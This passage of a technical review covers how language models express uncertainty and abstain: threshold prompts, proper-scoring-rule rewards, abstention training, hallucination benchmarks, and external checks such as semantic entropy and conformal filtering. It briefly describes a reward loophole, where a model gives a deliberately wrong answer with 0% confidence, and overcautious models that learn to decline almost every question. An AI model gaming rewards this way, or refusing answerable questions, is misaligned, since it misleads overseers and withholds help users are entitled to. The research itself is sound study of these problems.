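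A numerical threshold for abstaining is less vague than a verbal instruction. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal to state the scoring rule in the question. They gave every SimpleQA question to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the rule. Under a 75% threshold, for instance, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0.75 and a wrong answer earned nothing. This gives the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer and awarding nothing for abstaining.

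They also tested a simple procedure for reducing errors. The model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know". When no rule was stated, this procedure lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's, for example, fell from 71% to 61%.

The table gives average scores per question on the penalty scale, where a model that always abstains scores 0. Moon quotes the figures for penalties of 3 and 9 from the extended data of the *Nature* paper.

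| Model | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 1, stated, two attempts | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at a penalty of 1, and the two-attempt procedure helped further. With the procedure alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.52 and GPT-5 scored 0.28, both higher than the same model's score with the stated rule. The procedure and the stated rule were about equally effective for the other two models.

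In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. A model's score is negative exactly when the share of its answers that are right is below the threshold. So when the models were instructed to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right. The scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the threshold to a sound estimate.

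### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon designed a test to separate these possibilities. The test mainly used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training. The models answered short factual questions with the rule stated in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

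| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. This increase doesn't show that the models were following the rule, because they abstained slightly less often when the threshold was higher. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

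A model that follows the rule and gives KING-TV a 60% chance of being correct should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75% and 90%. Raising the threshold should never turn an abstention into an answer. Without the added line, the models abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model did so on 40%. Fixed estimates cannot produce these reversals under the rule, although Moon notes that stating a threshold might change a model's estimate and that some reversals could be noise.

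With the "I abstain" line, most of these reversals disappeared because the models declined almost every question. That would be consistent with the rule if a model assigned nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, but those estimates would be badly calibrated. At the 50% threshold, the released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions, yet it got about 155 of those right when forced to answer. Across the twelve models, calibrated self-assessment would have led them to answer 46% of the questions at that threshold, with 71% of the answers right, but they answered 7% with the line.

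An abstention rate of 93% could not rise much further, so Moon also looked at four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Wording had far larger effects. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when the model did not know the answer, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

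The models may have had no usable estimate to compare with the threshold, so Moon tested this by supplying one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the twelve models averaged 0.037. The test doesn't isolate the comparison perfectly, because some models' own assessments of the answer affected their decisions about as much as the supplied probability did. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But without a supplied probability, raising the threshold changed these two models' abstention rates by only about 3 points.

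The models' stated confidence did little to guide their decisions either. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Moon also tested whether the models chose the wrong questions to leave unanswered, by comparing their choices with a ranking based on self-assessment. On average, the models gave up more correct answers than the ranking would have, but this is weak evidence because the direction of the difference varied between models and the result changed with the grading method.

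### Taking the threshold out of the prompt

In another arm of the study, Moon had each model answer every question instead of letting it decide whether to answer. Moon then showed the model its answer in a fresh conversation, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as its self-assessment. Moon calculated how often answers with a given self-assessment were right on questions with known answers, and released an answer only if this recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold.

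Raising the threshold can never make such a system answer more questions. It answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. On the scale that gives credit for abstaining, it beat the "I abstain" prompt by 0.067 points per question at 50%, apparently mostly because it answered more questions. At 75% there was no clear difference.

Those results used labelled answers from the same question sets. When Moon calibrated the system on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered too freely, presumably because the same self-assessment meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA. At 75% it scored 0.071 points below the "I abstain" prompt, and worse than a system that always abstained. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, but it still beat the prompt at 50%. An outside threshold therefore gives reliable control over how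 often a system answers, but its accuracy depends on calibration data that resemble the questions in use.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The training did not generalise well. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which it had not been trained on, but 31% at the stricter 50%. At 75% it normally answered 1%, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 90%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But the same instruction still undid the abstention, and at 75% the model still scored no better than it would have by always abstaining.

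An attempt to train OLMo 3's stated confidence failed more clearly, with two of the three resulting models giving 29% for almost every answer. But both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B in a single run, so these failures are better evidence about one recipe on one model than about training in general.

Moon mainly tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with the largest at 32 billion, and used only short factual questions. The small models' flat response to the threshold may not carry over to frontier models, since the four in the *Nature* experiment did respond to it. Size may also matter among open models. With the original rule and no added line, OLMo 2 32B scored well above what always abstaining would score at the 75% threshold. But larger models don't follow thresholds closely either. In earlier work by Kumaran and colleagues, which Moon summarises, large models abstained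 more as the threshold rose, yet GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

### When stated incentives help

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for incentives in a prompt. Their prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer and states the payoffs, which in the main test were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

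The table converts their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence, same coverage | 38 | 18 | 44 |

Compared with the plain question, I-CALM removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost about a fifth of the right ones. Simply allowing the model to say "I don't know" removed more errors than I-CALM but also halved the right answers. With that permission, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful. Across three models, I-CALM's abstentions separated errors from right answers an average of 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at the same coverage. The exception was GPT-5 mini, for which a simple cut-off on its stated confidence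 did slightly better.

Zong and colleagues report that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of any part of the prompt. Asking for confidence kept the model from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles further concentrated abstention on likely errors. The reward's strong effect seems at odds with Moon's finding that raising the reward for abstaining hardly changed anything. Moon suggests that the two results are compatible if offering a reward matters much more than its size.

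The I-CALM prompt made GPT-5 mini's abstentions more useful than simply permitting it to abstain did, but it did not make the model maximise the stated payoffs. Under those payoffs, answering is worth more than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, and 64.5% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were right. It earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining.

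### What prompts change

Prompts reliably change how often a model hedges or abstains, sometimes by a great deal. They can also bring out information that a plain answer leaves out. Asking GPT-5-mini for a numerical confidence rating on PopQA gave a better signal than asking it to hedge, and I-CALM withheld errors more selectively than simply permitting the model to abstain. These gains are useful to developers who can't retrain a model, and they take almost no effort.

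No prompt in these experiments reliably tied a model's wording, or its decision to answer, to a particular level of confidence. "Probably" did not keep a distinct meaning across tasks, and "75%" in an instruction worked more like a general request for caution than a threshold. The size of the effect depended on the model and on small changes of wording, so a prompt that works well for one model may stop another from answering.

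For the same reason, frequent abstention is poor evidence of honesty. Moon recommends that evaluators also report whether decisions change with the stated threshold and which questions the model answers. A developer who needs a model to answer only above 90% confidence should therefore test it at several thresholds, on questions with known answers and in the exact wording users will encounter, before relying on the instruction.

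## What does training add to prompting?

Training can adjust a model's weights when its stated confidence turns out wrong, which goes further than prompting it to be honest about its confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed this early on in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence such as "61%". The training labels were GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem, so if it got 19% of one type right, every answer to that type was labeled 19%.

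The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction, and the model's calibration carried over unevenly to new questions. Lin and colleagues tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for giving the same confidence every time and 0.37 for GPT-3's token probabilities. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better than a constant confidence, and the token probabilities did better than both.

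### A penalty that favours the true probability

These labels were crude. "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label just because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication. Scoring rules make such labels unnecessary. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated confidence and the outcome, right or wrong, into a penalty. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest penalty on average.

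The squared error behind the Brier score is proper. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model cannot change the second term by stating a different confidence. The first term is zero only when q equals p. The table shows average penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, under squared error and two other formulas.

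| Stated confidence | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty | Plain distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The logarithmic penalty, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. Plain distance is not proper, because when an answer is more likely right than wrong, the average penalty keeps falling as confidence rises. A model trained on it would learn to output full confidence for every such answer.

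### Using the penalty as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the score is a proper scoring rule, the program only has to check whether each answer was right, so nobody needs to know the true probability behind any single answer.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with the logarithmic rule. The model answered a trivia question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Only the rating earned a reward, so accuracy stayed at 63%. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The AUROC gain is more important because relabelling the old ratings could not have produced it. The trained rating also had a higher AUROC than checking whether repeated answers agree, which reached 0.82 and requires many more responses.

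The gains shrank on unfamiliar material. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but AUROC reached only 0.66. On a test of common sense, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and ECE did not improve.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. This creates a loophole, because a model rewarded only for calibration could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and score perfectly. Their reward therefore adds a point for being right:

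reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true probability, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly. The logarithmic rule does not work in this formula. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence would earn 0.

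Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many questions had incomplete evidence. They also separated the effect of the reward from that of a prompt telling the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number.

| Training and prompt | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets |
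|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward and analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The prompt improved calibration a little and the reward improved it much more, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.40 before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the calibration reward roughly halved the error to 0.21. That is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the trained model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

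### A number at the end or a warning on the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of training with methods that need less computation, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and five sets of factual questions. The reward for a stated confidence of q is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is equivalent to Damani and colleagues' formula.

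| Method | Answers right | ECE | Wrong answers given above 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Rescaling all confidences by one factor | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Rescaling that adapts to each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on prepared confidence labels | 21.1–22.4% | 0.204–0.226 | 7.3–8.6% |
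| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Judged by ECE alone, rescaling is a strong alternative to fine-tuning, given that it doesn't change the model. But it left more than half of the wrong answers with confidence above 50%. Fine-tuning on prepared labels removed most of these confident errors but also lost some right answers.

The trained model's ECE of 0.036 is lower than in the paper's other evaluations, where it ranges from 0.049 to 0.133, though the untrained model's ECE is also higher there, at 0.383 to 0.647. Some of the remaining error is underconfidence. On trivia questions, the trained model got 68% right, but its average confidence was roughly 48%.

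A confidence score at the end of an answer doesn't show which step of the reasoning was doubtful. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under this scoring, writing the marker raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%.

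After training, the model marked about 82% of its wrong answers, up from 46%. It also marked about 36% of its right answers, up from 3%, so the marker is better for flagging answers to check than for deciding which ones are wrong. The markers appeared throughout the reasoning, early enough for a system to step in, for example by searching for a document.

### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers on tests, and developers can also use this scoring as a training reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. A right answer receives 1, "I don't know" receives 0, and a wrong answer receives a penalty that the developer sets.

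Eleven frontier models answered mathematics, medical and science questions with a prompt that stated the penalty for an error. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty was 100 points. Training had a much larger effect than prompting. The next table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model per 100 difficult mathematics problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
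|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | almost none |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 34 |

When trained with a penalty of 1, the model avoided nearly half of its errors and lost about one right answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed about half of the remaining errors but lost 25 right answers. That is a large loss, but when wrong answers are scored with a penalty of 10, this model averages about 0.35 points per problem, while the model trained without a penalty averages about -0.25. The eleven frontier models, which were told the penalty only in a prompt, also fell below zero as the penalty rose.

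Harsher penalties can make a model decline too often. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline everything. With a penalty of 10, it briefly declined 97% of the easy puzzles during training, then returned to declining about 10% of them while still declining almost all the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this recovery as a sign that the model was learning which puzzles it could solve.

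Each of these models has one level of caution built into its weights. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust its caution to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly. Moon's trained model similarly failed to follow thresholds reliably.

Mathematics and logic problems may also be a favourable case, because a model's working often contains detectable signs that it has gone wrong. Recalling a fact offers fewer such signs. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions with a similar reward. Across twelve runs, none of their changes to the training setup brought consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might succeed.

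Abstention training can also make a model abstain too often on new material. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested an older method that sorts questions into "known" and "unknown" and fine-tunes the model to express doubt about the unknown ones. After this training on one dataset, Llama 3 8B answered 26% of trivia questions correctly, down from 68%.

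An and Xu's own method rewards agreement between stated and internal confidence. The model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". "Sure" earns the reward if at least five of the ten answers mean the same thing, and "unsure" earns it otherwise. A separate reward for right answers discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer with confidence. This version still answered 62% of the trivia questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions that people had typed into Google fell from 37% to 22%.

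### Reasoning training can weaken abstention

Training for other goals can make models worse at declining to answer. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before answering, usually for a reward that counts only right answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares two such models, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model and the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions were more accurate on mathematics and science questions but worse at declining questions that have no answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer had the same two effects. A system prompt that described when not to answer improved abstention in both kinds of model, so prompting remains useful even after training has weakened abstention.

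Newer models still have this problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they abstained less well than their chat versions, even though they wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. As the title indicates, rewarding shorter reasoning helped, which suggests that the choice of reward causes the harm, not reasoning itself. Shi and colleagues' success with including a few unanswerable problems in the training set supports this interpretation.

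### Where released models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from knowledge stored in their parameters. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines it as

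wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. This differs from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and from the share of its answers that are wrong. The rate also counts as hallucinations some errors that this report would not, because the formula treats hedged wrong answers the same as other wrong answers.

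The table combines results from the paper *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) with the latest ones. The last column and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
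| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 2026 | at least 45% | 4% | about 2% at most |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate for its time, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly and gets only 12% wrong, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer. Confusing the hallucination rate with the share of wrong answers would therefore reverse the two models' ranking.

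The minimum accuracy for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a news article that makes this mistake by saying the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Voss also reports that the lowest rate among 25 models in the Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, was about 22%, for Grok 4.2, so the best rate has fallen a long way within the year. The comparison is not exact, because the October 2026 version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models presumably got those questions right, so removing them should change accuracy more than the hallucination rate.

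A low rate isn't enough to show good self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because the model also answers many questions correctly. If Voss's figure is right, at least 95% of its full answers are correct. The benchmark doesn't show how many questions the model declined but could have answered correctly.

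Google does not appear to have explained publicly what brought the rate down. A reward for abstaining, better self-assessment or a stricter internal cut-off could each have done it. Artificial Analysis blames high rates on tests that don't penalize wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues do, but its scores can't confirm the cause for any particular model.

### Self-knowledge or a style of hedging?

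Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, in which case training would teach it when people expect doubt and nothing about its own knowledge. Their arithmetic problems partly guard against this, because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a human's. Copying human hedges also would not have helped the model learn to use five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", as levels of confidence, yet it did slightly better with these than with words like "low" and "high".

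Surface cues are harder to rule out. Lin and colleagues built a simple predictor that saw only the operation, the number of digits and the number format. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.127 for the fine-tuned model (lower is better). On questions with several right answers, the scores were much closer, at 0.297 and 0.290. The cues could therefore account for much of the model's performance on the questions with several right answers, but not on multiplication and division.

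The later studies also give mixed evidence. A uniform style of hedging cannot raise AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model must have learned to better distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But it could have done this partly by learning which kinds of trivia are hard, which would help explain why AUROC dropped to about 0.65 on other subjects.

Guo and colleagues found that training for stated confidence hardly changed their models' internal representations and mainly affected the confidence digit in the output. They conclude that the training sharpened an existing signal. This fits *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers. Training also raised the correlation between stated confidence and the model's success on repeated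 attempts at a question from 0.31 to 0.56.

None of this evidence separates a model's knowledge of its own answer from a sense that the question is hard. That would require the kind of experiment Yona and colleagues call for, which changes the model's internal state and checks whether its stated confidence changes accordingly. Guo and colleagues took a first step by swapping internal states between runs. Swaps at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while swaps at random points in the reasoning had a larger one. The confidence therefore seems to draw on the whole line of reasoning, though they call this evidence suggestive. Training probably brings out some real self-knowledge and also adds cues about difficulty, but nobody has measured how much of each.

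### Labels that go stale

Prepared training labels can also become outdated when later training changes which questions a model can answer. Suppose a developer finds that a model cannot name the station that first showed *To Serve and Protect*, and trains it to answer "I don't know". If a later round of training includes a page about the series, the model may acquire the answer but still decline to give it. Worse, a model that learned to be confident about a fact may remain confident after losing the fact.

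Calibration training can itself change how often a model answers correctly. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning on confidence labels reduced the share of right answers, so labels based on the old model did not quite fit the new one. Damani and colleagues saw a larger drop when they fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 44%, compared with 51% without that step, possibly because the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

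Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem while it runs, because it scores the model's current answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that having to keep up with a changing model may be why the skill transfers better. Once training stops, the link between knowledge and confidence is fixed in the weights, and later updates can make it inaccurate. A developer who adds new facts, or trains further for accuracy alone, would need to measure calibration again and probably repeat the calibration training.

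## Can a check outside the model decide better when it should answer?

A check outside the model lets the model answer every question and then decides whether to release the answer. It needs a signal, which is a score that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and a rule that turns the score into a decision. Moon's external threshold and the two-attempt agreement procedure are both such checks. The checks in this section get their signals from the model's own behaviour, without looking up documents about the question.

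### Three ways to get a signal

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model whether its answer is true, as Moon did, and read the probability it gives to "True", which researchers call P(True).

Another way is to sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Their system samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple form of the calculation:

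semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of sampled answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. If all ten answers name KING-TV, the entropy is 0. If four name KING-TV, four name a second station and two name a third, it is about 1.05. If each answer names a different station, it is about 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were older ones such as LLaMA 2. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, in which case the entropy will be zero. The method can also fail to group answers that agree. When some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998" for the launch of a television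 service, it put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

The remaining option is a probe, the small classifier described earlier that reads a model's internal activations. A developer marks a set of the model's answers as right or wrong and trains the probe to predict those marks. Running it takes almost no compute, whereas semantic entropy needs ten answers to every question. However, the probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested averaged 0.69 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

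The best signal depends on the model and the questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several signals on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and adds a new one based on geometry. This signal measures how strongly, and in what direction, the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. It then compares this pattern with those of earlier right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROC on four of the paper's six datasets.

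| Signal | Natural Questions (search queries) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Simple Questions (Wikidata facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Geometry | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy did worse than chance, which makes sense if the model repeats its misconceptions consistently. The geometry signal did best throughout, but this comparison favours it because it was the only one of the four trained on labelled answers.

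### From a score to a cut-off

Developers can use labelled examples to convert an entropy of 1.05 into a probability of being right, or to correct a raw P(True) of 90%, which may be unreliable. Platt scaling, a common method, takes the log-odds of the raw confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies them by a number w, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. The developer chooses w and b to fit the labelled answers. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, a raw 90% becomes 65% and a raw 60% becomes 43%, so a cut-off of 50% would release the first answer and block the second.

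Training a model to abstain is the obvious alternative, but the two approaches are hard to compare fairly. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may or may not be better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore adjusted the outside cut-off until it answered the same share of questions as the trained model. They then split the error rate among the answered questions into parts:

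error rate = r/c − a − d × (1 − c)/c

Here r is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, and c is coverage. The term a is the net number of errors that training corrected, as a share of the answered questions. The term d is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the earlier example of twenty answers, r was 0.4, and a threshold of 80% withheld ten answers, five of them wrong. If a is zero, the error rate is 0.8 − 0.5, or 30%.

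Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The table shows average error rates at matched coverage. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on questions labelled as unknown, while TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining. The last column is for a model that had ordinary training for accuracy before the cut-off was applied.

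| Compared at the coverage of | Model trained to abstain | Original model, cut-off on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, cut-off on a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat the cut-off on the original model because it gave more right answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the semantic entropy cut-off. With token probabilities as the signal, the cut-off reached only 59.5%, so an outside check matches training at choosing what to decline only when its signal is strong.

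When the model behind the cut-off was also trained for accuracy, the outside check did slightly better than TruthRL on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and the check did slightly worse with the other two models, so the result is closer to a draw. But the outside check has a practical advantage because a developer can move its cut-off at any time. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

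### A cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off that worked on labelled examples may not work on the next question. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the cut-off so that the chance of failure has a known limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to long answers by removing doubtful claims and keeping the rest.

The system splits an answer into separate claims and scores each one, for example by counting how often the claim appears in five further answers. Suppose an answer contains claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the one at 0.6 is false. The lowest safe cut-off for this answer is just above 0.6, which removes the false claim but also the true one at 0.3.

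Suppose a developer has 99 calibration answers in which people have checked every claim. The developer finds the lowest safe cut-off for each answer, sorts the 99 values and uses the 90th smallest for all new answers. At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claim.

This works because a new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which can be ranked with the others even though nobody knows its value. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 calibration answers, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so the filter removes every false claim. In general, with n calibration answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the developer sets the cut-off at the value in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The proof holds for any scoring method, even a random one,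 but a poor method raises the cut-off and so removes more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested filtering out claims from GPT-4's answers, with 50 hand-checked answers from each of three datasets. Before filtering, about a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For answers to search queries, it raised the share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims.

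The guarantee is only an average over all questions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it may not hold for each topic or type of question. A system could meet a 90% target with 99% on easy topics and 81% on equally common hard ones. An empty answer also counts as a success because it contains no false claim. Filtering each claim separately also causes problems in reasoning, as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out, because the filter can remove one step of an argument and keep a later step that depends on it.

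### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The ranking argument requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. In practice, they should come from the same kinds of questions, the same model and the same settings. If users start asking harder questions, a new answer is more likely to need a cut-off above the chosen one, and the 90% figure no longer holds.

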